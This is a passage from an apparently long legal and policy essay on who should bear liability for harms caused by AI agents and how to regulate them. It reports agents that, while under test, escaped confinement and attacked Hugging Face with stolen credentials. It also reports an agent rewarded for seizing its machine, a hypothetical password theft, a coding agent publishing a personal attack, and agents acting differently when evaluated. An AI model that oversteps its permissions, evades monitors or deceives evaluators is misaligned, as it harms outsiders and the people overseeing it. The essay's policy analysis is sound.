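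The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the body of civil law that covers negligence and defective products. Ropes & Gray add that the result could differ for an agent that contacts other companies' servers directly instead of through the user's browser. The court observed in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether this exposes Perplexity's customers to lawsuits. A contract does not help the supplier in case B, because the kitchen fitter never registered or agreed to any terms.

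### Negligence and the autonomy defence

A victim can win a negligence suit without proving that anybody wanted the harm. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm in a way the defendant could have foreseen. In case B, the supplier would argue that the owner should have restricted the agent's browser, or that the developer should have tested what its agent does at a locked page.

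*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses two incidents from early 2026 in which agents also did harm outside laboratories. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In the other incident, a volunteer software maintainer rejected a contribution from a coding agent. According to the volunteer, the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on them. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog, and hadn't read the post before it was published.

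Contract law can deal with the Davos sponsorship fairly easily. It generally goes by what a person's words and conduct would lead others to believe, even if he privately intended something else. A federal statute from 2000 recognises contracts that an "electronic agent" makes without human review, but Baker McKenzie point out that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind. A court would ask whether the organisers could reasonably believe that the agent had authority to spend that much. It could answer that without deciding whether Heyneman or his agent intended anything.

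Negligence is harder to apply, because no one could have predicted that particular sponsorship or blog post. Some scholars reply that courts should define the risk more broadly, as the risk that agents will sometimes overstep their instructions. Yao accepts that this establishes a duty of care, but objects that courts would still not know how to divide the blame between user and developer. He would have them read the log of the exchange between user and agent to find where the agent departed from its task. This requires agents to keep logs, and a bill from Senator Mark Warner would make consumer agents keep records of what they do, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

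In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that courts should adopt a general rule that defendants owe a duty of care in cases where autonomous agents cause personal injury. Judges would still examine the facts of each case to decide whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote. A developer could no longer escape a duty to strangers by arguing that its agent was unpredictable, but it could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

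California's AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, removes a related excuse. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may no longer defend a civil suit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, stress that the law is narrow. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame one another, and the statute doesn't make anyone who took proper care liable.

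Under AB 316, the developer in case B can't tell a Californian jury that the agent acted by itself. It can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to look for a leaked password, which relies on much the same facts. But autonomy alone no longer ends the case, so the developer has to present evidence about what it knew and tested. Since the summer of 2026, any plaintiff can answer with published reports of agents that stole credentials to finish a task. This supports Delangue's view that existing law can adapt, because a harm that was hard to foresee in 2024 may be easy to foresee in 2027 without any new statute.

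The supplier may still lose a negligence claim, because American courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses, and copying a price list causes no injury or property damage. Abungu's proposal wouldn't help either, since it covers only personal injury.

### Defective products

A victim can also argue that the agent was a defective product. For decades, American courts mostly treated software as information or a service, which kept it outside the strict rules on products. Gervais and Nay see this changing. Their main example is Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies. Her fourteen-year-old son killed himself after forming an intense attachment to one of the company's chatbots. A federal judge in Florida let several of her claims proceed on the theory that the company had designed the chatbot dangerously. As Lee and colleagues note, the judge did not decide who was right,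 but she could let the claims proceed without deciding whether the chatbot intended anything.

A victim who claims that a design was defective generally has to show that a safer one was feasible. OpenAI's experiments with the instructions and software of Codex might supply that evidence, and a plaintiff could ask why a developer sold an agent without such measures. Product rules would not help a victim like Hugging Face, however, because the agents that attacked it were being tested and were not on the market.

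In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, makes the best scholarly case that this body of law needs only modest adjustment. He rejects the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. As The Regulatory Review summarises his argument, the distinctive problems arise only with complex systems and with systems whose benefits go partly to third parties. Proving what caused a harm is difficult, but courts face similar difficulties in medical malpractice. His main refinement is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, meaning a flaw that a product has when it leaves the factory, such as a crack in a bottle.

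Under American law, a manufacturer is usually liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful, while a plaintiff who alleges a bad design has to show that a better one was available. A court that adopted Herbosch's refinement could therefore hold developers liable for flaws in training without finding that they were careless. That liability might extend to the training run in which OpenAI's system rewarded an agent for seizing control of its machine, if the court counted rewards as training data. Herbosch may well be right that tort law can deal with agents, but courts would have to examine how developers build models, which advocates of regulating uses want the law to leave alone.

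### An employer's liability without an employee

If a clerk at the kitchen firm had stolen the price list to meet the deadline, the supplier could probably have sued the firm. An employer generally pays for the torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The same rule seems natural for AI agents, and the victim would not have to argue about what the owner should have foreseen.

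Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, so it applies only if the employee has committed one. A clerk has a legal duty not to take other people's data. Software has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it can't breach one, and there is no tort for the employer to answer for. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, an article from the Osgoode Hall Law Journal, proposes a new category to solve this. Machines would be legal agents without being legal persons, and whoever deployed them would pay for the tortious harm they did in the course of deployment. Of all the reforms in this area, this one best fits the slogan "Regulate uses, not models", because it places liability on the deployer.

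O'Keefe and his co-authors would go further in their article on law-following AI. They propose legal duties for the agents themselves, without necessarily making them legal persons. The agent in case B would then have acted unlawfully, and a court could attribute the act to somebody. They also want developers to design agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal actions, even ones that would serve the user's goal. They think this is feasible because AI systems can already reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers would not have to translate each statute into code. A future agent might look up the relevant law, keep track of changes and ask for help with hard cases.

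However, an agent can know a rule and still break it, as the attack on Hugging Face in July showed. The law is also often unclear. In March 2026 a federal judge thought Perplexity's agent was probably breaking the hacking statute, and in August three other judges thought Perplexity probably wasn't. A shopping agent designed to follow the law would have had to decide which view was right. Neither problem defeats the proposal, since some acts, such as stealing a password, are clearly illegal, and training can presumably make agents more obedient than they were in July. But the proposal regulates how companies build agents, so it doesn't fit the slogan "regulate uses, not models."

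Courts would also have to decide which harmful acts fall within the agent's job. Employers aren't liable for what an employee does on what lawyers call a frolic of his own, and the usual test is whether he meant to serve the employer at all. Yao would apply this doctrine to agents that drift from their instructions. The theft in case B served the owner's purpose, so the owner would probably be liable, while the coding agent's attack on the volunteer is harder to classify. Gervais and Nay argue that a broad instruction widens the job and so increases the user's exposure to liability. This would remove the incentive that worried Kolt, which was that owners could escape liability by giving their software more freedom.

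It is also unclear who the employer is. Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent in ways its user can't see, according to The Regulatory Review. For instance, a developer might configure a shopping agent to favour stores that share revenue with the developer.

Gervais and Nay propose letting courts treat some of an agent's conduct as intentional, which would avoid most of these puzzles. They list five factors for deciding when to do so: how far the agent went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design invited people to rely on it, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was. No court has adopted the list. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* defends letting judges update the law of agency case by case, arguing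 that nobody can design a complete framework in advance. That approach has worked well for earlier technologies, but it is slow, and some victims have to lose or settle before the rules become clear.

### The firm's ten principles

The advocates' most complete liability plan is a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. Several of its ten principles would help victims. a16z wants no immunity for people who harm others with AI, more money and expertise for enforcement agencies, and special rules where needed in medicine, in mental health and for children. Others would protect companies, for example by capping damages, setting a deadline after a product's release for bringing claims, and dismissing weak suits quickly. The rest concern constitutional rights, the division of work between Congress and the states, legal protection for developers who report their own failures, and experiments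 with temporary relief from liability.

The principle that matters most for agents is a presumption that users are liable for "prompted outputs". A defendant could rebut it where responsibility clearly lies with the developer, as in a16z's example of a developer that "intentionally designs a product to commit wrongdoing". These phrases describe a user who asks for something illegal and a developer who builds something illegal, and case B involves neither.

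If "prompted" covers anything an agent does after somebody gives it a task, the theft is a prompted output and the kitchen fitter is presumably liable. She could avoid liability only by showing that the developer was clearly at fault, but nobody designed the agent to steal. She would be answering for something she neither wanted nor knew about, although a16z justifies the presumption by citing people who "engage in illegal behavior". If "prompted" covers only what the user asked for, the presumption doesn't apply, and the supplier must again rely on claims of negligence or product defects. This narrower reading fits a16z's reasoning better, but the guide doesn't settle the question.

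The guide leaves some room for holding developers responsible. It introduces intentional wrongdoing with "such as", so there could be other examples. a16z accepts that developers might owe a duty of care where they could reasonably have anticipated a harm and they meaningfully contributed to it. It also accepts the usual test for defective designs, which compares the benefits of a safer design with its costs. Both would fit an agent that had learned in training to get around obstacles.

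A victim's lawsuit might end before the victim can use them. a16z recommends the presumption partly because it would let developers win many cases on a motion to dismiss, which comes before the parties have to hand over evidence. The evidence of what a developer knew about its agent is mostly in the developer's own training and test records. Even OpenAI, which had its own records, was slow to spot the rise in probing. A supplier that can't see such records has little evidence to rebut the presumption.

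a16z also wants each defendant to pay only its own share of the fault. If a court found the developer 70 percent responsible for a $100,000 loss and the developer had gone bankrupt, the supplier would collect $30,000 from the kitchen fitter and bear the rest. The firm has a reasonable purpose here, which is to stop plaintiffs from pursuing whichever startup has money for harms it barely caused. The cost falls on the victim.

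The presumption gives a clearer and better answer for a developer's own tests. OpenAI wrote the prompts for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so under the broad reading OpenAI is the liable user. Legislators could also remove most of the difficulty in case B by limiting the presumption to acts that the user requested or knowingly allowed.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Legal economists often recommend placing liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. a16z endorses the idea in general but warns against applying it bluntly to developers.

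Suppose a developer's agent has 10,000 business users, and for each user there is a 1-in-1,000 chance every year that the agent does something unrequested that costs an outsider $2 million. That is an average of ten incidents a year, or $20 million of harm. If every user spends $500 a year on supervision, they spend $5 million in total but prevent only one incident in ten, or $2 million of harm, because they can't see or change much of what the agent does. If the developer spends the same $5 million on retraining and testing the agent, it prevents eight incidents in ten, or $16 million of harm.

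| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users supervise more | $5 million | $2 million | Loss of $3 million |
| Developer fixes the agent | $5 million | $16 million | Gain of $11 million |
| Developer's fix, if it also costs each user $1,500 in lost usefulness | $20 million | $16 million | Loss of $4 million |

If users are liable, supervision costs each of them $500 but reduces their expected damages by only $200, so a sensible user skips it and pays when something goes wrong. If the developer is liable, it saves $16 million in damages by spending $5 million. On these figures, a rule that always makes the user liable leaves most of the preventable harm in place.

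A defender of user liability can reasonably reply that customers would push the developer to repair the agent, or buy from a competitor that had repaired its own. A user who faces an expected bill of $2,000 a year should be willing to pay up to $1,600 extra for the repaired agent, and the repair costs only $500 per user. This works if customers know the risk and can tell a repaired agent from an unrepaired one. A large bank might manage that, but a kitchen-fitting firm probably can't, at least until somebody publishes reliable comparisons.

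a16z's own objection concerns usefulness. It gives the example of an application that normally refuses to produce illegal content but can be worn down by repeated manipulative prompts. To remove the remaining risk, the provider might have to refuse whole categories of request or give blander answers, and every honest user would have a worse product. If the developer's fix has this effect and costs each of the 10,000 users $1,500 in lost usefulness, that adds $15 million. The total cost is then $20 million for $16 million of prevented harm, and the fix no longer pays. The break-even point is $1,100 per user.

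This is a serious objection, and no one has measured how much usefulness real agents would lose. There is some reason to expect the loss to be smaller for unrequested acts than for a16z's manipulated chatbot, because a filter against illegal requests also blocks some legitimate ones, while the kitchen fitter never wanted a stolen password and loses nothing she values if the agent won't use one. But customers pay for persistence. The agents in Gervais and Nay's experiment did best when they abandoned a failing approach and invented another, and a developer that trains an agent to give up sooner at access restrictions may find that it also gives up sooner on problems it could legitimately solve.

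When the fix costs more than the harm it would prevent, ten outsiders a year still lose $2 million each. Under a negligence rule, they might recover nothing, because neither the developer nor the users skipped a precaution that was worth its cost. A legislature could make the developer pay anyway and let it spread the $20 million over its customers, at $2,000 each. That would compensate the victims and make the agent's price reflect the harm it does, but it is the strict liability that Ball and Leicht fear would paralyse deployment.

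### Harms that no defendant can pay for

All these rules depend on somebody being able to pay. A company can't lose more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger possible harm gives it no more reason to be careful. If an agent had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $500 million, and a $100 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying. But a developer with $20 billion in assets would have an expected loss from a lawsuit of at most $20 million, so it would not buy the precaution if it looked only at its legal exposure.

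Harm can be too large for the responsible party to pay for, whether a person or an AI agent chose the act. A terrorist who used a chatbot to cause $500 billion in damage couldn't pay for it. Insurance helps only up to the policy limit. Criminal penalties might add some deterrence when a person chose the harm, but they are least likely to apply when an agent did. A legislature that wants precautions against harms this large has to require them in advance.

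The damages caps in a16z's guide would further limit what victims could recover. The firm cites two American precedents, the compensation programme for vaccine injuries and a 1994 law that protects makers of small aircraft from suits over old planes. In both cases, Congress limited liability for products that regulators already had to check. The Food and Drug Administration licenses a vaccine before anyone can sell it, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design. The firm does not propose a similar check for AI models.

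## Does the argument survive if running an agent counts as the regulated use?

Defenders of "regulate uses, not models" need some duties that apply before any harm occurs, at least where the harm could be too large for anyone to pay for. Their best option is to count running an agent with live access to money, networks or accounts as a use in itself. The law already regulates driving as well as the crimes people use cars to commit, so a driver needs a licence and number plates whatever her trip is for. A law on agents could likewise regulate running an agent, whatever its owner wants it for, without regulating models.

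If running an agent counts as the regulated use, the premises that failed in case B hold again. In that case, the kitchen fitter asked for a supplier's prices and her agent logged in with a leaked password. She chose to give the agent a browser and the firm's email account, even though she didn't choose the theft. A rule about that decision can apply to her, and the threat of a fine can change how she makes it. Counting running an agent as the use also fits Casado's remark that the rules for a computer in an airplane depend on where somebody installs it.

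Treating running an agent as the regulated use does stretch Ng's definition of an application, which requires a particular purpose. The kitchen fitter's agent might price worktops in the morning and chase unpaid invoices in the afternoon. A rule on running it would have to depend on what the agent can access, since nobody can list all its purposes.

### Permissions, identities and logs

On 1 May 2026 the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance on agents that it wrote with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance isn't binding, but a legislature could turn much of it into duties for whoever runs an agent.

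The agencies emphasize limiting access most. They say an agent should have only the access its task requires, through credentials that expire when the task is done. In their example, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and, to save trouble, gives it broad access to the company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool connected to the agent gains all of that access and can change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made them.

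Each agent would also have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and the organisation would block any agent missing from its register. It would keep logs that the agent can't alter. A person would have to approve actions where a mistake could do serious damage, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. The people who design or run the system would decide which actions need approval, because an agent could otherwise exempt itself. If an agent did something unexpected, the system would automatically reduce its permissions.

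Such limits have to exist outside the agent. Desai and Riedl mention a security researcher at Meta whose agent ignored her instructions about archiving her email. If the email program blocks an agent's delete commands, the agent can't delete messages even when it ignores its instructions.

| Rule | What it could do in case B | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent can read the supplier's public pages but can't submit a password | The agent finds a flaw in the software that confines it, as OpenAI's agents did |
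| An identity for each agent | The supplier's website notices that the agent doesn't belong to the customer whose password it has | The agent uses an ordinary browser and looks like a person |
| Logs | The owner and the supplier can trace the password | The log is too long for anyone to read in time |
| Human approval | The owner gets a message asking whether the agent may log in | She has had fifty such messages this week and taps "yes" |
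| Power to revoke access | The owner or the supplier cuts the agent off | The agent has already copied the prices |

The agencies expect individual safeguards to fail and recommend several that overlap. None of the five rules depends on how much computing power was used to train the model.

### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to making the running of an agent a regulated use in law. He introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. The bill is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to let customers use an agent of their choice to shop or manage their accounts, and the agent would owe those customers certain duties.

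The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that Warner released in June, shows how such duties might work. It covers agents whose authority from the user is documented, limited in scope and revocable. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could later remove the provider from its register. The agent would have to keep records in real time, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and get the user's specific permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. A platform could block an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud, whose provider hadn't registered, or whose user had withdrawn consent.

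A violation doesn't require intent. The provider must take reasonable measures to keep its agents within these duties, and it is accountable to the FTC for a "pattern or practice" of violations by any of its agents. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. These duties apply to running the agent, whichever model it uses. Defenders of the slogan need a rule of this kind, and this example shows that legislators can draft one.

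The draft would do little for the victim in case B, however. It protects users from their agents, and it requires only platforms with more than 50 million American customers to give agents access. Only users, platforms and agents could complain to the FTC, so a worktop supplier could not. Davis Wright Tremaine note that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The bill also assumes that agents will enter a platform through a separate "door", and doesn't deal with agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's shopping assistant does. These are gaps in one consumer bill, though, and Congress could write a broader one.

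### Limits set by banks and shops

Desai and Riedl think much of this protection already exists. Their argument starts from how an agent acts. A language model only produces text. To let it do anything else, a programmer gives it a hidden list of the available tools and the format for requesting each one. When the model writes a request in that format, ordinary software picks out the request and passes it to another system, such as a shop's or a bank's, which can refuse it.

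Desai and Riedl illustrate this with a historian, Marla, who tells her agent to buy any references on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. A seller's pricing software has got into a bidding war with a rival's and listed a rare book for $24 million. The agent orders it, but Marla's card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit, and the agent reports that it couldn't buy the book. Nobody had to foresee the mistake or understand why the agent made it. Desai and Riedl add that sellers and banks can refuse all requests from a company whose agents cause too many returns and disputed payments, which gives the company a reason to fix them. The Regulatory Review reports that they also want developers to build agents that explain a plan before carrying it out, which would give the user a chance to stop it.

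This is a good argument for regulating the running of agents. A credit limit applies equally to a person, a small model and a large one, and Desai and Riedl are right that it controls an agent more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit. But this kind of control works best in commerce, where card companies have spent decades learning to catch fraud and the harmful act needs somebody's cooperation. If the book had cost $4,000 and Marla had a limit of $5,000, the payment would have gone through. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need its cooperation, because they used other people's credentials and flaws in its software.

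### A limit on acting alone

A regulator could also restrict how long an agent acts before a person checks on it. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, argues that the length of time matters more than how the agent was developed. He rejects computing power as a measure, partly because training thresholds are weak and partly because the computation an agent uses while it works is hard to count. Agents store results for other agents to use later, several people may run the same agent without knowing of each other, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

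He would count actions instead. He assumes that any single action is harmless in normal circumstances, because developers can identify and exclude harmful ones when they build the agent. A combination of a few actions is not much riskier. But nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions is safe when an agent has chosen them to work together. In its simplest form, his rule raises the limit by one action at a time, based on experience. If we know that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk, then sequences of T actions carry low risk, and the agent may take T actions in a row. For example, an agent with a good record at 20 actions could try 21.

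The number of actions would matter even if the actions were unrelated. If each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing serious harm, the risk would be about 1 in 5,000 over 20 actions and nearly 1 in 10 over 10,000. Osogami's rule also has a practical advantage, because an inspector can count actions without knowing everything about the agent's environment.

His main concern is human extinction, and his assumption about single actions suits that better than theft. In case B the theft takes only a few actions. The harmful one is logging on, which agents with browsers do routinely, and it is a crime there only because of whose password the agent uses. A limit on the number of actions low enough to prevent this would make the agent useless. A limit for each agent would also miss a group that divides up a long task, as the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face did, so a regulator would have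 to count the whole group's actions.

### Agents that a company is testing

None of these rules would help Hugging Face if they applied only to agents that work for customers. Ng draws the line there in his Senate statement, where he treats a system under test as still "essentially a piece of math". By that definition, OpenAI was not yet using its agents when they broke into another company. His proposal to tighten rules as an application gains users gives the same result, since OpenAI's test had no users.

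Defenders could say that running an agent with live access counts as a use, even inside the company that built it. They would then have to define live access, which the incidents of 2026 show is difficult. The British institute AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, so any sensible version of the rule would cover that case. But Anthropic believed its test machines were offline, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet, so a rule that depends on the company's intention would exempt both. If the rule depended on actual access instead, OpenAI's duties would have begun only when its agents reached the internet, which is too late for a precaution.

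To cover OpenAI from the start, the law would have to apply whenever a company runs an agent that might reach outside systems, including by breaking out of a test. It would also have to cover training. The agent that tried to escape because it needed files from Google Drive was doing a training exercise, not a safety test or a job for a customer.

This is regulation of research and development, which LeCun called "incredibly counterproductive" in 2023, and the title of Perault's essay for a16z, *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, rules it out too. How much they would concede by accepting it depends on the rule. A light one could require a company to confine its agents, watch them while they run, stop the test after a warning, and notify any outsiders who may have been harmed. It wouldn't limit the size of a model, control what researchers study or stop anyone from publishing results. LeCun's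 main worry is who will still be able to do research, and a light rule would affect that much less than a licence would. Biologists work under rules like these when they handle dangerous microbes. Perault himself said that the law should penalise the release of a virus from a laboratory, and letting agents loose on other people's computers is a kind of release.

The harder problem is that the rule would also cover a graduate student testing a small agent on her laptop, since that agent might reach outside systems. If she has to follow the same rules as OpenAI, LeCun's complaint is justified. A legislature could exempt her by setting a threshold for the power of the model or the wealth of the developer, but that is model-based or entity-based regulation. It could instead adapt Ng's idea of reach and count the agents running at once and the systems they can access. That would keep the rule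 use-based and distinguish the student, who runs one agent, from OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands. But the number of agents is a rough guide to risk, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 got malicious code onto 15 real systems in a single test run.

Senator Mark Warner presented the AI AGENT Act, which would regulate how people run consumer agents, together with a model-based bill, the Secure AI Development Act (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The second bill would apply to models because of how advanced they are, requiring a secure testing environment for the country's most advanced models before deployment. It would also set up a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, modelled on the one in aviation.

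### Deciding what an agent may do

A rule that an agent should have "limited permissions" can't be applied until someone decides what the limits are. Whether the kitchen fitter can safely let her agent fill in login forms depends on how often an agent built on that model will try a password it shouldn't have. She can't tell that from the model's price or the way it writes. The security agencies recommend that organisations introduce agents in stages, evaluate them continuously, and use the results to widen or withdraw their access. So someone has to evaluate how the model behaves in order to set the permissions.

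One reply is that she needs to know nothing about the model if she treats every agent as a possible thief and gives it only the company's public price lists. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in July that organisations should not assume agents will always behave as intended, and the joint guidance recommends agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. This is prudent advice for now, but as a permanent law it would forbid much of what people want agents for, including managing their email and paying their bills. It also assumes that the barriers will hold, which depends on how good the agent is at getting past them, and the agencies tell organisations to test that too.

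A defender could also say that the owner should evaluate the agent instead of the developer, as a bank can with its loan software, but a small firm runs too few jobs to measure rare harms quickly. Suppose an agent commits an unrequested harmful act in a fraction p of its jobs. The chance that it gets through n jobs without one is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the owner needs about 3,000 jobs without an incident. At ten jobs a week, this takes almost six years, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then. A developer with 10,000 such customers could collect records of 3,000 jobs in a morning.

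Even the developer's figures depend on the quality of its tests. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. They add that current evaluation methods are immature. A small change of wording can alter the result, and tests only partly reproduce the conditions in which people use agents. Anyone who wants to regulate agents faces this problem, including those who would regulate models directly, because they would rely on the same tests.

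The agencies advise developers as well as the people who run agents. They want developers to look for cases in which an agent achieves a goal by a method nobody intended, and to train it with security limits as well as performance targets. Desai and Riedl also rely on training. After explaining how banks and shops restrain an agent, they turn to harms outside commerce, such as defamation, and argue that restrictions on the underlying model also restrict any agent that uses it. At a minimum, they say, developers should train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, though they admit that these words are vague and that the aims can conflict. An agent that steals a price list to meet a deadline is a fair example of such a conflict, because it is being helpful at the expense of being harmless.

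Defenders can accept all this without giving up much. Requiring information about a model is different from restricting it, and a16z has already proposed that a federal office test what models can do and that developers disclose basic facts about them. Warner's draft offers another way to get the information, since the FTC could recognise independent bodies that assess agents periodically. An agent with a certificate in good standing would be presumed to meet its duties. The assessors would examine the finished agent, which Ng would call an application.

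But a certificate is only useful while the agent stays the same, and a developer can replace the underlying model overnight. Someone would have to tell the assessors about the change and let them test the agent again. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to require security, logging and notice of incidents in their contracts with suppliers of agents. A large bank can insist on such terms, but the kitchen fitter accepts the terms on the supplier's website. To guarantee her the same information, the law has to impose a duty on the developer, even if that duty is presented as part of a rule on use.

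### Agents on people's own computers

So far the kitchen fitter has rented her agent from a company that regulators can find, but she could instead download an open-weight model and run it on her own computer. Desai and Riedl describe OpenClaw, a program that runs on the user's machine with whichever model he chooses. It can use his email and web browser and run any command he could type, including ones that change or delete files. It had about 2 million weekly users before OpenAI bought it.

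If models are to stay unregulated, rules on running agents have to cover all of these people. Warner tries to cover them in his draft by counting a user who runs an agent on his own behalf as a provider. The user would have to register with the FTC before his agent could use a platform's special entrance, and he would formally owe himself a duty of loyalty. If all 2 million of OpenClaw's weekly users registered and an official spent ten minutes on each, this would take about 330,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 160 people. The FTC could leave some of this to outside certifiers and accept users' own declarations at first. But it would learn very little from a declaration by somebody who has never tested his agent, and the agent could avoid the entrance by using the user's ordinary browser.

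The driving comparison is somewhat encouraging, because governments license millions of drivers and most comply without direct supervision. But police can see an unlicensed car on the road, while outsiders would find it hard to tell an agent on a home computer from its owner. Cars must also meet safety standards before anyone drives them, so road law doesn't rely on drivers alone.

A stronger defence is that the law doesn't need to find every user if it can rely on the banks, shops and websites that agents deal with. Marla's card company would have refused the $24 million payment whether her agent came from OpenAI or ran on a laptop. The law could require such businesses to check agents' identities and turn away any they can't identify. This would work for the largest businesses, but everyone with a website would have to pay for protection against other people's agents. The worktop supplier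 would need the kind of defences a bank has, and it probably couldn't afford them.

Defenders could also ask the makers of programs like OpenClaw to build in safe settings, such as a confirmation before any deletion. This fits the slogan, because such a program is an application by Ng's definition, and it would help the many people who never change a setting. But anyone who can write software could still connect a model to a browser without those settings.

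It is uncertain whether home users need to be regulated. OpenAI and Anthropic made the models behind the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, and either ran them or supplied them for testing. Desai and Riedl report that case studies of malicious behaviour by OpenClaw all involved malicious users. If open-weight agents seldom do things their users didn't ask for, existing law on fraud and hacking covers most of the danger, and light rules would be enough.

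If agents turn out to commit violations often, the power to revoke access will matter most. A company that rents out an agent can retrain it or switch it off for every customer at once. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't recall the copies, so each owner has to learn of the fault and act on it. A legislature could reduce the burden on owners by requiring developers to test models before publishing them. If it refuses because it wants to leave models alone, it will have to regulate far more people than SB 1047 would have, including the small firms that Ng and a16z wanted to protect from compliance costs.

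## Would regulating the companies that build agents do better?

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose placing the duties on the companies that develop the most advanced AI, which in 2025 meant five to ten firms in the United States. This avoids the choice between regulating models and regulating millions of users.

### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on general-purpose models counts, so a company could spend $2 billion on software for analyzing X-rays without being covered. The $1 billion threshold is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing power.

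Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug makers with banks to explain why the law should regulate the company. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. A failure in a bank's procedures, however, can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is why much of banking law regulates the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like the bank, because it keeps changing its models and the software around them, and a fault in one of its systems can spread to the others.

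Some of the dangers they describe do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's own AI in check, or a developer might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. In another of their examples, a company has a very capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test by itself, but together they could be dangerous. A rule about the conduct of any company that spends $1 billion a year on AI can cover all of this, including tests and internal deployment, because it applies even when the company's latest system has no users.

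The approach also avoids having to specify how much change makes a model new. A law that required a report on every new model would have to do this, because developers constantly retrain and combine the models they have. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals. It would disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in whatever it was training, storing or running, and how it had looked for them. It would also report any major decisions it made between these regular reports that were likely to add a serious risk.

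This determines which companies are covered, but not what they must do. The possible duties range from publishing information to the constant inspections and licences that apply to nuclear power stations. In between, the law could require a written plan for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose among these, and admit they might disagree with each other about them.

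### The three cases without a thief

Under a moderate version of such regulation, a covered developer would have to test its agents for dangerous tendencies, write a plan for controlling its own experiments, let an outside auditor check that it followed the plan, and report its findings.

The plan would have mattered most in case D, where an agent escaped during the developer's test and took a real supplier's price list. The developer's duties would have begun before the test, regardless of whether it had customers or meant the agent to reach the internet. The developer would have had to check the barriers, decide in advance who could stop the agent, and watch the agent while it ran.

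OpenAI could have stopped the real agents too. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains, they reached the public internet but never copied themselves out of OpenAI's systems, so they were still running on computers the company controlled. But OpenAI already had barriers and an alarm, and its staff let the tests continue after the alarm went off. Requiring a plan and an alarm would therefore have made little difference. It might have helped more to require that someone outside the testing team decide whether to continue after an alarm.

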